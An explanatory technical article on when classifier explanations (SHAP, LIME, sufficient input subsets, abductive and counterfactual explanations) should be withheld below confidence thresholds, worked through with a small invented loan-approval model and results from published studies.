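# Withholding model explanations when the classifier is uncertain: confidence thresholds for counterfactual and attribution methods

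## Classifier confidence, explanations and the option to withhold them

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers also give each class a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence in that class. Modern classifiers are hard to understand, so researchers have built explanation methods that give some account of a single decision, such as which parts of an application weighed most. Some of these methods return nothing when confidence is too low. With others, a designer can add a rule that withholds the explanation when confidence is below a chosen level. This is related to the reject option, an older technique that lets a classifier decline to classify a case.

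Suppose a bank approves loans when its classifier's confidence in approval is at least 0.50, and an applicant scores 0.51. The bank approves the loan, but a slightly lower income would have reversed the decision, so a list of reasons could make the outcome look firmer than it was. Yet applicants and bank staff have the most use for an explanation in close cases like this one. Whether the software should withhold the explanation depends largely on whether explanations of uncertain predictions are worse than explanations of confident ones.

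### A loan model and four applicants

A small invented model makes the terms concrete. The bank records three features for each applicant: income, credit history and debt. It standardises them, so that the average applicant has 0 on each and the values run from -2 to 2. The model adds them up into a score,

S = 2·income + history - debt,

and turns the score into a confidence in approval with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-S)). Approval needs a confidence of at least 0.5, which is the same as S of at least 0. "Approve" stands for people who would repay.

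| Applicant | Income | History | Debt | S | Confidence in approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | -0.2 | 3.0 | 0.953 | approve |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.731 | approve |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.769 | approve |
| D | -0.5 | -0.2 | 0.3 | -1.5 | 0.182 | refuse |

Unless otherwise specified, "confidence" means the model's confidence in the class it predicts. For D that class is refusal, and the confidence is 1 - 0.182 = 0.818, which is higher than the model's confidence in approving B or C. The difference between confidence and approval score matters when someone codes a threshold, because a bank that explained only decisions with an approval score above 0.8 would never explain a refusal.

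### What a confidence of 0.8 means

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and observed frequency. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) explain that a class with a score of 0.8 should turn out to be the true class 80% of the time. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) gives the formal condition as P[Y = y | f(X) = p] = p for every p between 0 and 1. An overconfident model gives probabilities further from 0.5 than the true ones, and an underconfident model gives probabilities closer to 0.5.

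Real classifiers vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared LeNet, a small early image network, with the larger and more accurate ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while ResNet's was well above its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, so the 2017 result does not generalize to all neural networks.

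Calibration results are mixed for tables of numbers, the kind of data lenders and hospitals mostly use. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran 21 classifiers on such data and tried five methods of correcting the scores afterwards. Beta calibration improved log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened, in 67% of instances. Platt scaling, a very common method, improved it in about half. Models that were already strong seldom gained and sometimes got worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports a simulation in which every patient's true risk is known, and even 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration for any model.

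A confidence threshold of 0.8 can mean different things for different classifiers. If a model is overconfident, the threshold lets through predictions that are less likely to be correct than the designer intended.

### Attributions and counterfactuals

An attribution scores each feature's contribution to the prediction. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which take a weighted average of how much the output changes when a feature joins each possible group of the other features. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple model to the results near the original case.

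If the loan model's features are independent, the Shapley value for each feature's contribution to S is the feature's weight times its value. Applicant A gets +2.0 for income, +0.8 for history and +0.2 for low debt. Applicant C gets +2.4 for income, 0 for history and -1.2 for debt.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example of telling a loan applicant that a 10% higher income would have secured the loan. If the person can make the changes, they amount to recourse. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation that minimises a penalty for missing the target class plus a penalty for distance from the original input.

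Applicant D needs S to rise by 1.5. Raising income from -0.5 to 0.25 achieves this, as does a smaller move on all three features that raises income by 0.5, raises history by 0.25 and lowers debt by 0.25. Both counterfactuals are correct, and Artelt and colleagues note that there is often no obvious way to choose which to show. Instead of searching for a counterfactual, Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training example with a different label, which guarantees a realistic case but may lie further away.

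Faithfulness, one of two common measures of an explanation's quality, is how well the explanation reflects what the model computed. One test replaces a supposedly important feature with its average value and measures how much the output changes. Setting A's income to its average of 0 lowers S from 3.0 to 1.0, which matches the 2.0 in the attribution. An explanation that named credit history as A's main strength would fail this test, because replacing credit history with its average lowers S by only 0.8.

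An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly or when the explanation is recomputed. LIME's altered copies are random, so two runs on the same applicant can differ. How stable an explanation looks also depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues take the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, over nearby points. By that measure, the Shapley values for S are equally stable for all four applicants, because the largest ratio is always 2, the weight on income. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) instead compares the ranking of the features before and after adding noise. By that measure, applicant B's explanation looks unstable, because history contributes +0.4 and debt -0.4, and the slightest change to the input determines which of them ranks second. Neither result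 depends on the classifier's confidence for B itself.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The model's confidence is nearly the same for B and C. Suppose, though, that the bank has records of thousands of past customers much like B, 73% of whom repaid, but of almost nobody with both C's high income and heavy debt. The model's 0.731 for B is then a well-founded estimate of the repayment rate in a mixed group, while its 0.769 for C is an extrapolation.

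B's uncertainty is aleatoric because the classes overlap in the data, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. C's is largely epistemic because the model has seen too little relevant data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best guess based on little data. A single probability is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

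Uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, whether more cases, more features or a richer model (*Subjective Risk Decomposition*, 2026). The usual distinction between reducible epistemic uncertainty and irreducible aleatoric uncertainty is too loose because it leaves out the resource. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added. Similarly, data on how long people have held their jobs might separate the customers who resemble B into good and bad risks.

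The shorthand also fails in the other direction. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the training data come from one place, while the outcome at a second place depends on a hidden coin flip. One record from the second place removes the uncertainty about it, which no number of further records from the first can reduce. Doubling the files would help about as little for a bank whose customers never resemble C, because it would need loan records from somewhere else.

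People commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Young proves that under some kinds of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same, so low disagreement is weak evidence that the model has had enough training data.

### The reject option, coverage and selective risk

A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer on some inputs, usually so that a person can take over. Research on it goes back at least to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Typically, the designer picks a measure of certainty r(x) and a threshold t, and the classifier abstains when r(x) is below t. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the highest class probability for r(x), which is what "confidence" means here. With two classes, this probability is never below 0.5, so only thresholds above 0.5 have any effect.

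*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies in regions where the model cannot recover the link between features and outcome, for instance because the classes overlap, while novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Confidence can be used to detect ambiguity but is often useless for detecting novelty, because many classifiers, such as logistic regression, learn how outcomes depend on features but not which inputs are common.

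The loan model, which has the form of a logistic regression, shows the problem. An applicant at the extreme corner, with income 2, history 2 and debt -2, has S = 8 and a confidence of 0.9997, whether the bank has seen ten thousand such applicants or none.

Two quantities describe how a reject option performs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier f with a selection function g, which is 1 where the classifier answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of g, the share of cases answered. Selective risk is the expected loss on the answered cases:

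selective risk = E[loss · g(x)] / coverage.

In one test, an image classifier reduced its error rate from about 6.5% to 0.9% by classifying only 79% of the photographs.

For explanations, coverage is the share of cases in which the user sees an explanation, and selective risk is the share of those shown that are unreliable. Not all writers use the terms this way. Suppose that of the four applicants, only C has an unreliable explanation. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 25%. A confidence threshold of 0.75 withholds B's explanation but not C's, so coverage falls to 75% and selective risk rises to 33%. A threshold of 0.8 also withholds C's, leaving A's and D's, so coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 0%.

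Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that for this kind of selection, a confidence score only has to rank cases correctly and need not be a true probability. Poor calibration is therefore tolerable to a degree, because a designer can adjust the threshold to suit the model, but a poor ranking is harder to fix. Withholding explanations requires ranking them by reliability, and classifiers are not trained to produce confidence scores that do this.

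### Three places for the threshold

An input threshold is the minimum confidence the classifier must have in a prediction for it to be explained. Checking it takes little computation, because the confidence is available before the explanation is generated. In the hypothetical case above, a threshold of 0.8 would allow explanations for A and D but not for B and C. Zhu et al. and Mikriukov et al. also run their checks at this point, but they test epistemic uncertainty instead of confidence. Such a test could withhold C's explanation and allow B's, if the estimate of epistemic uncertainty were reliable.

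A target threshold applies only to counterfactuals. It is the minimum confidence in the *desired* class that the changed input must reach. The counterfactual that raised D's income to 0.25 lies on the decision boundary, where confidence in approval is 0.5. A target threshold of 0.8 would require an income of about 0.94, nearly doubling the increase the bank asks of D, from 0.75 to 1.44. D's original confidence of 0.818 does not affect this requirement, so the boundary counterfactual fails a target threshold of 0.8 even though the refusal passes an input threshold of 0.8.

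A quality threshold is the minimum estimated quality an explanation must have before the user sees it. The estimate may or may not use the classifier's confidence. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, train a second model to score explanations, using measures of faithfulness and stability together with human judgments. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, estimate how much a fast, approximate attribution is likely to differ from a slow, accurate one. A quality threshold directly targets what the designer cares about, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of quality, which often takes substantial resources to produce.

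### What the system holds back

When a case falls below a threshold, the system can withhold only the explanation or withhold the prediction as well. Zhu and colleagues' method rejects the attribution or counterfactual when epistemic uncertainty is high, but keeps the prediction. They suggest replacing the explanation with a message that the model lacks training for such a case. Stradiotti and colleagues withhold both the prediction and the explanation when the explanation's estimated quality is below the threshold, and pass the case to a human expert.

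They argue that a bad explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong prediction, and that a model should withhold any prediction it cannot explain satisfactorily. But this also discards correct predictions whose explanations are bad, and each rejected case takes up an expert's time. Withholding only the explanation keeps the prediction, but it can leave a person like D refused without a reason, which is illegal in some settings.

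The right response depends on why the explanation is unreliable. If the explanation method is at fault, for example because LIME's random copies gave a noisy result, the prediction is unaffected and can still be used. If the training data included hardly anyone like the applicant, the prediction is unreliable too, and it is hard to see why a bank should withhold the explanation but still act on the prediction. Zhu and colleagues' rule therefore looks incomplete for a lender, though it may be adequate where the prediction is only advice.

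A system can also respond to uncertainty without withholding the explanation. When a fast attribution is doubtful, Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine it with a slower one, so every user receives an explanation. They use "coverage" to mean the share of cases in which the fast version suffices. Mikriukov and colleagues consider sending uncertain cases to a more computationally intensive method instead of deferring them. This helps when the uncertainty comes from the simpler method, but not when the classifier lacked the necessary data.

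In all these schemes, a designer chose to withhold an explanation that the method had produced or could have produced. A method can also search for an explanation and find none. Suppose that D can change only income and that the bank sets a target threshold of 0.98. At the maximum income of 2, D's score is 3.5 and the confidence in approval is 0.971, so no search algorithm could find a permitted counterfactual that reaches 0.98. In contrast, the software can compute B's attribution, which is +1.0 for income, +0.4 for history and -0.4 for debt, but the bank has decided not to show it under an input threshold of 0.8.

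The two cases may look identical on the screen, with an empty box where the reasons should be. D's box is empty because the model would not give approval at that confidence for any income within the permitted range, whereas B's is empty because of a policy that the bank could change at any time.

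## Explanations that exist only above a confidence threshold

Some explanation methods have an input threshold built in. Two of them explain a decision by naming a small set of features that is enough to produce it. For sufficient input subsets, "enough" means confidence stays high when averages replace all the other features. For confidence-aware abductive explanations, it means confidence stays high whatever values the other features take. Both methods leave low-confidence predictions unexplained, but only the abductive definition requires this.

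### Sufficient input subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that alone keeps the model's output f at or above a threshold τ. The method runs the model on altered inputs and needs no access to the model's internals.

The alteration is masking, which replaces a feature's value with one that carries little information. Carter and colleagues use the feature's average over the data. They also tried replacing words in beer reviews with randomly drawn words, and across 10,000 replacements the model's output changed about as much as it did with averages. Averages, unlike random words, give the same result on every run. Zeros changed the output more, which suggests that they carried information for the model. In the loan model, zeros and averages are the same, because the bank standardised each feature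 to have an average of 0.

Trying every subset of features would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut with three steps:

1. Starting from the full input, mask whichever feature lowers confidence least. Repeat until no features remain, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features in the reverse order until confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the first sufficient subset.
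3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features. Stop when the remaining features no longer reach τ together.

The output is a collection of subsets with no features in common. Carter and colleagues want it to meet three criteria. Each subset must reach τ by itself, no smaller set inside a subset may reach τ, and the features outside the collection must together fall short of τ. The third criterion ensures that the collection holds all the evidence the model needs for its decision.

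With τ = 0.9, applicant A needs a score S of at least about 2.197. A's income contributes 2.0 to the score, credit history 0.8 and low debt 0.2. Masking debt lowers the score least, to 2.8. Masking history next leaves 2.0, and masking income leaves 0. The method then restores income, which gives a confidence of 0.881, still below τ, and then history, which raises it to 0.943. A's sufficient subset is therefore {income, history}. Debt, the only feature left, gives just 0.550 by itself, so the search ends.

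The set {income, debt} would also have passed, with a confidence of 0.9002. The method does not report it because subsets in a collection cannot share features, and income is already used with history. A bank could tell A that income and history were enough for the model, but not that they were the only sufficient pair.

Step 1 has to continue until every feature is masked, even after confidence first drops below τ. Carter and colleagues show why with an image of a handwritten 9. As the method masked pixels, the network's confidence dipped to the threshold of 0.7 and later recovered. The full procedure found a subset with a confidence of 0.704, which was much smaller than the subset it would have found by stopping at the dip.

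Because confidence can fall and rise again in this way, the shortcut meets the second criterion only approximately. Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single feature of a subset brings confidence below τ, but masking two or more at once might not. They also show that the method meets all three criteria exactly for models that, like the loan model, add up weighted features and pass the total through an increasing function, provided confidence on the fully masked input is below τ. A subset can meet all three criteria and still look meaningless to a person, because the criteria concern only what the model responds to.

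### Predictions outside the method's scope

Carter and colleagues say their method applies only to inputs with f(x) ≥ τ. They define the decision as the model's output reaching τ, so below τ there is no such decision to explain.

The choice of τ determines how many cases can have an explanation. For handwritten digits, they set it at 0.7, and almost all the test images qualified. For networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, they set it at the 90th percentile of the predictions, so only about one sequence in ten qualified. For beer reviews, where the network predicts a rating between 0 and 1, they explained predicted ratings of at least 0.85 as positive and those of at most 0.45 as negative, so a review with a predicted rating of 0.6 would have had no explanation.

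With τ = 0.9, applicants B, C and D all fall outside the scope. A search would have failed for B anyway, because B's best subset, {income, history}, gives a confidence of 0.802 when the method masks debt. It would also have failed for D, whose refusal has a confidence of 0.818, because all three of D's features count towards refusal and masking any of them lowers that confidence.

C, by contrast, has a subset that reaches 0.9. The model's confidence in approving C is 0.769, with income adding 2.4 to the score and debt subtracting 1.2. When the method masks debt, income alone gives a confidence of 0.917. The search would find this subset without the check on the full input. According to the documentation of seqgra, a software package that implements the method, the function returns an empty list if the full input is below the threshold, and by convention a subset doesn't count as a valid sufficient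 subset unless the full input also passes.

The restriction is therefore a choice of scope. It is sensible for C, because "income alone is enough for 0.917" would describe a more confident approval than the one C received and would leave out C's debt, the reason the confidence is low. Carter and colleagues show that in models with the loan model's form, a sufficient subset never includes a feature that counts against the decision. The subset might still be useful to someone who wanted to know what would make the model more confident about C, and there is no mathematical reason to withhold it.

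The method also returns no subset when the fully masked input already reaches τ. The model would then make the same decision about an average case, so no feature of the actual case is needed to justify it. Carter and colleagues call this "a sort of default decision". The seqgra documentation advises users to check beforehand that the prediction on the fully masked input is uninformative.

A lender could easily run into this. The bank approves applicants at a confidence of 0.5, which is also exactly what the average applicant scores. If the bank used 0.5 as τ too, no approved applicant would have a sufficient subset, however strong the application. A higher τ would exclude approved applicants whose confidence was below it. B, for example, has a sufficient subset only when τ is above 0.5 and no higher than B's own confidence of 0.731. B's result would be empty at τ = 0.5 because the threshold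 is not above the average score, and at τ = 0.9 because it is above B's confidence, so software should record which check failed.

### Abductive explanations

Masking tests one replacement value for each feature. Income and history may be sufficient when A's debt is set to the average, but that doesn't establish what the classifier would predict if the debt were 2. An abductive explanation avoids this problem because it is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class whatever the other features are.

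*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents an abductive explanation as a rule: if these features have these values, then the model predicts this class. The rule has no exceptions, and it is minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would create an exception.

In the loan model, each feature runs from -2 to 2, so the worst possible income contributes -4 to the score, and the worst possible history and debt contribute -2 each. If the bank fixes A's income and history, the score is at least 2.0 + 0.8 - 2 = 0.8. If it fixes income and debt, the score is at least 2.0 + 0.2 - 2 = 0.2. Both minimums are above 0, so either pair guarantees approval. Income alone does not, because the score could fall to -2, and neither do history and debt together. A therefore has two abductive explanations, {income, history} and {income, debt}.

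Computing explanations for real models requires a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes the usual procedure for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. The procedure starts with all the feature values and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, the solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with the remaining values but gets a different class. The procedure restores the removed value only if the solver finds one.

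One pass through the features is enough because the guarantee is monotone, meaning that adding features to a set that guarantees the class never breaks the guarantee. If removing history creates a counterexample, that counterexample will still exist after debt is removed, so the procedure never has to test history again.

Ordinary abductive explanations exist at any confidence. If no smaller set of feature values guarantees the model's prediction, the complete set does, because it describes an input the model has already classified. B's abductive explanation contains all three features, because the bank might refuse if any one of them were left free.

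### The Minimum Confidence Threshold

An abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. A's explanation, {income, debt}, also applies to an applicant with the same income and debt but the worst possible credit history, whom the model would approve with only 0.55 confidence. Chagas and colleagues argue that users may read such an explanation as evidence that all the cases it covers are equally safe.

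They define the Minimum Confidence Threshold, or MCT, as the score closest to the decision boundary among all the inputs that an explanation covers. If the predicted class is +1, for which the score is positive, this is

MCT(E) = min S(x′) over all inputs x′ that share the feature values in E.

For the other class, the MCT is the corresponding maximum. The sigmoid function converts the MCT into a guaranteed confidence. For A, the explanation {income, history} has an MCT of 0.8 and a guaranteed confidence of 0.69, while {income, debt} has an MCT of 0.2 and a guaranteed confidence of 0.55. Both explanations are correct and minimal, and each has two features. The model's own confidence for A is 0.953. Despite its name, the MCT is a property of an existing explanation. The user sets a separate threshold, τ.

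A confidence-aware abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values whose MCT is at least as far from the boundary as τ. To find one, Chagas and colleagues keep the removal procedure but change the test. The solver now finds the lowest score that the remaining values allow, rather than checking whether any counterexample exists, and a feature stays out only if that score still meets τ. Setting τ at the decision boundary gives ordinary abductive explanations.

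The order in which the procedure tries to remove features affects which explanation it finds. Suppose it tries removing income, then history, then debt. Under the ordinary test, it keeps income, drops history and keeps debt, so A gets {income, debt}, the explanation with the weaker guarantee. If the bank requires a guaranteed confidence of 0.6, the procedure can't drop history because {income, debt} guarantees only 0.55. It drops debt instead, which leaves {income, history}, an explanation that is just as short and has a stronger guarantee. For this reason, Chagas and colleagues recompute the explanation from scratch when a user asks for more confidence, instead of adding features to the old one.

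They prove that the new condition is also monotone. Fixing more features leaves fewer matching inputs, and the minimum over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the full set. A single pass therefore still gives a minimal explanation.

Under masking, confidence is not monotone in this sense. Confidence is 0.917 with C's income alone and falls to 0.769 when C's actual debt is restored. A sufficient subset for C can therefore exist at a threshold that C's full input does not meet.

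### Why no guarantee can exceed the prediction's own confidence

The abductive definition rules out what happened with C. An explanation consists of some of the input's own feature values, so the input is always one of the cases it covers, and the minimum score over those cases cannot be higher than the input's own. Chagas and colleagues give the example of an input with a score of 3, for which no explanation can have an MCT above 3. Applicant A also has a score of 3, so no choice of features could guarantee A a confidence above 0.953.

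The converse also holds. If the input's confidence is at least τ, the complete list of its feature values meets the threshold, so at least one explanation exists. An input therefore has a confidence-aware explanation exactly when its confidence reaches τ.

The table compares the highest confidence any feature set reaches under masking with the highest any feature set can guarantee. D's figures are for refusal.

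| Applicant | Model's confidence | Highest under masking | Highest guaranteed | Sufficient subset at τ = 0.9 | Confidence-aware explanation at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | income, history | income, history, debt |
| B | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.731 | none | none |
| C | 0.769 | 0.917 | 0.769 | none, by convention | none |
| D | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | none | none |

At this threshold, A needs all three features for the guarantee, compared with two under masking. An explanation that lists every feature is true but gives little information about which ones mattered.

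Anyone coding the method should first compare τ with the input's score, because the removal procedure that Chagas and colleagues publish assumes that τ is valid. If someone ran it on B with τ = 0.9, every removal would fail the test and the procedure would return all three features, which guarantee a score of only 0.731. The output would look like an ordinary but long explanation.

The guarantee concerns the model's score, so it is only as meaningful as the model's calibration.

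### What a stronger guarantee costs

Chagas and colleagues tested their method with XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, on four public datasets with two classes each. Every model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.90. They explained 100 randomly chosen instances from each class and used the Z3 solver to compute the guarantees. For each instance, they set τ at 25%, 50% and 75% of that instance's score. They left out 100% because it would often force nearly every feature into the explanation.

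The averages for class +1 show how weak the ordinary guarantees are:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Model's confidence | Ordinary: guaranteed confidence | Ordinary: length | τ at 75%: guaranteed confidence | τ at 75%: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 5.29 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.84 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 8.03 |
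| Spambase | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.89 | 19.12 |

For one class in Spambase, a dataset of e-mails, the model's average confidence was 0.92, but an ordinary explanation guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52, so it guaranteed little beyond the predicted class. Raising τ to 75% of the score increased the guaranteed confidence to 0.89 and the average explanation length from 13.25 to 19.12 features. The intermediate thresholds gave 0.71 with 15.15 features and 0.83 with 17.45. For the other class, the guaranteed confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and the average length from 12.45 to 18.47 features.

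The Spambase explanations became 44% longer, and the Mushroom explanations more than doubled in length. Chagas and colleagues call the growth modest because the extra features in Spambase are about 10% of the 57 available, but a person reading the explanation is more likely to compare it with the shorter version. Izza and colleagues list size as a weakness of even ordinary abductive explanations, which can be too long for a human decision maker to take in, and a list of 19 conditions seems likely to be too long.

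Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of instances had another explanation of the same length with a better MCT, and so a stronger guarantee. Mushroom had the fewest, at 5% and 1% for its two classes. The content of an explanation can also change considerably, as in one instance from Adult, a dataset of census records. Its ordinary explanation had five features and guaranteed a confidence of 0.51. The confidence-aware one had six features and guaranteed 0.89, but it kept only three of the original five, dropping age and occupation. A person who saw both explanations couldn't tell from them whether age mattered to the decision.

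The experiment set each τ as a fraction of the instance's own score, so every instance was certain to have an explanation. The results therefore do not show how many cases a fixed threshold would leave without one. In MAGIC the average confidence for class +1 was 0.84, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 would have excluded at least some cases and probably many.

The other limit is that the minimum is defined over every combination of values for the free features, including combinations that never occur. Izza and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally ignore how inputs are distributed. With more than 40 features left free, the e-mail that lowers the Spambase guarantee to 0.52 may be one that nobody would send. The guarantee is valid, but the lowest confidence among real e-mails that fit the explanation could be much higher.

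### Thresholds on the chance of keeping the class

Some related methods weaken the abductive guarantee to keep explanations short. Izza and colleagues study sets of features that preserve the predicted class with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. In their example, a decision tree has three features, and fixing two of them guarantees the class. Fixing one preserves it in 15 of 16 cases, or 93.75%, so one feature is enough if δ is 0.93.

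The threshold δ applies to the chance that the class stays the same, not to the classifier's confidence in that class. If history and debt vary uniformly over their ranges, fixing C's income alone leads to approval in 92% of cases. So {income} is a valid explanation of C's approval at δ = 0.9, even though the model's confidence in that approval is 0.769. Such a method can explain any prediction, however uncertain, because fixing every feature guarantees the same class.

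Softening the guarantee also means it is no longer monotone, so fixing more features can lower the probability of the prediction. If the bank fixes C's debt as well as C's income, the chance of approval falls from 92% to 80%. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, as a result, removing features one at a time does not always give a minimal explanation of an individual prediction. For such explanations, the guarantee is monotone only in the strict case (δ = 1). Finding a minimal set in the softened version is computationally hard even for decision trees, although Izza and colleagues found that simple removal usually succeeded in practice.

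In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) divide a three-dimensional shape into regions and look for the smallest group that preserves the class in at least a fraction τ of random replacements of the other regions. They assume monotonicity without proving it. Their program returns an empty set when it verifies no group within its limits on time, number of tries and group size. A low-confidence prediction does not directly cause this, but someone who saw "τ = 0.9" and an empty result could easily conclude that the classifier's confidence was below 0.9.

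### SHAP and LIME give scores at any confidence

Xing and Lagniez distinguish these methods, which test whether a set of features is sufficient, from attributions, which describe how much each feature contributes. A sufficient set may not exist at a given threshold, but contributions can always be calculated, so SHAP and LIME return scores whether the model's output is 0.99 or 0.5.

An applicant with an income of 0.5, an average history and a debt of 1 is exactly on the bank's decision boundary, with a confidence of 0.5. The Shapley values are +1.0 for income, 0 for history and -1.0 for debt. They are as precise as A's, and nothing in the calculation shows that the decision was close.

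Attributions don't guarantee that the features they highlight are sufficient for the decision. Income makes the largest contribution to C's score, at +2.4, but an applicant with the same income, the worst history and the highest debt would score -1.6 and be refused. Izza and colleagues consider methods such as SHAP and LIME unsuitable for high-risk decisions because the same explanation can fit both an approval and a refusal. That is a severe standard for methods meant only to measure contributions, though users may well read a large contribution as a sufficient reason.

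Carter and colleagues measured the gap on beer reviews. When they kept only LIME's highest-ranked words, as many as their own subsets contained, the network's output often fell well below τ. When they added words in LIME's order until the output reached τ, they typically needed 7.2% of the review, compared with 3.9% for their own method.

A designer who wants to withhold SHAP or LIME explanations at low confidence has to add a threshold separately, and neither method provides a basis for choosing it. The threshold determines whether A sees the attribution but does not change its content. By contrast, raising τ from 0.6 to 0.9 changes A's confidence-aware explanation from two features to three.

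## Requiring a counterfactual to reach a set confidence

A target threshold applies to the counterfactual, unlike the thresholds for sufficient subsets and abductive explanations, which apply to the original prediction. Raising the target threshold makes the suggested change larger, and above some level there may be no counterfactual that meets it.

### How a target probability enters the search

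Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation that many later methods adapt. They look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) - y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the output the user wants, and d is the distance from the original input x. The first term penalises missing the target, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

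In practice, they solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. λ has to grow because a small value puts too little weight on reaching the target. For example, the bank refused applicant D with a confidence in approval of 0.182. If the target is 0.9 and d is the straight-line distance, the penalty at λ = 1 is so weak that the best solution is to leave D unchanged. The solution's confidence rises to 0.78 with λ = 10, 0.88 with λ = 100 and 0.898 with λ = 1,000. It gets closer to 0.9 but never reaches it, so the designer also has to decide how large a gap to accept.

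The target score doesn't have to be high. In a test on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give each person a risk score of 0.5. One answer was an insulin level of 154.3, which gave a score of 0.51. A two-class model is most uncertain at 0.5, so a counterfactual like this shows where the decision boundary is but not how to move far from it.

### What higher confidence costs

In the loan model, the shortest change that brings D to a confidence of τ has length

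(ln(τ/(1 - τ)) + 1.5)/√6.

The numerator is how much D's score S must rise, and √6 is the most S can rise per unit of distance, given the weights 2, 1 and -1.

| Target confidence | Income | History | Debt | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.25 | -0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | +0.78 | +0.39 | -0.39 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | +1.23 | +0.62 | -0.62 | 1.51 |
| 0.99 | +2.03 | +1.02 | -1.02 | 2.49 |

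Raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.35 to the length, raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.55, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.98. The sigmoid function flattens as it approaches 1, so each extra point of confidence adds more length than the one before.

One reason to require more confidence is that a counterfactual at exactly 0.5 has no margin. It fails if D's income ends up slightly lower than planned, and it may fail if the bank retrains its model. Another reason, given by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) in *FACE*, is that a person who follows the advice will get the loan but has a high risk of defaulting if the model is very uncertain about their new position. If the loan model is well calibrated, about half of the applicants on the boundary would fail to repay, which is bad for them as well as for the bank.

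### Why a search comes back empty

Sometimes none of the changes a person can make will reach the target confidence. If D can raise only income, and by at most 1.0, S rises from -1.5 to 0.5 and the confidence in approval reaches only 0.62. Under the same limit, a target of 0.9 would leave the bank with no counterfactual for anyone it refused. Every refused applicant has an S below 0, and the largest permitted rise in income adds 2, so none of them can exceed a confidence of 0.881.

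In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) study parts of the feature space where no permitted action changes anyone's decision, which they call confined regions. For linear classifiers, their method searches for these regions directly, so a lender can find them before any applicant falls into one. They consider only whether the decision changes. But requiring higher confidence from a linear model just moves the boundary an applicant must cross, so a designer could run the same check on a proposed confidence threshold.

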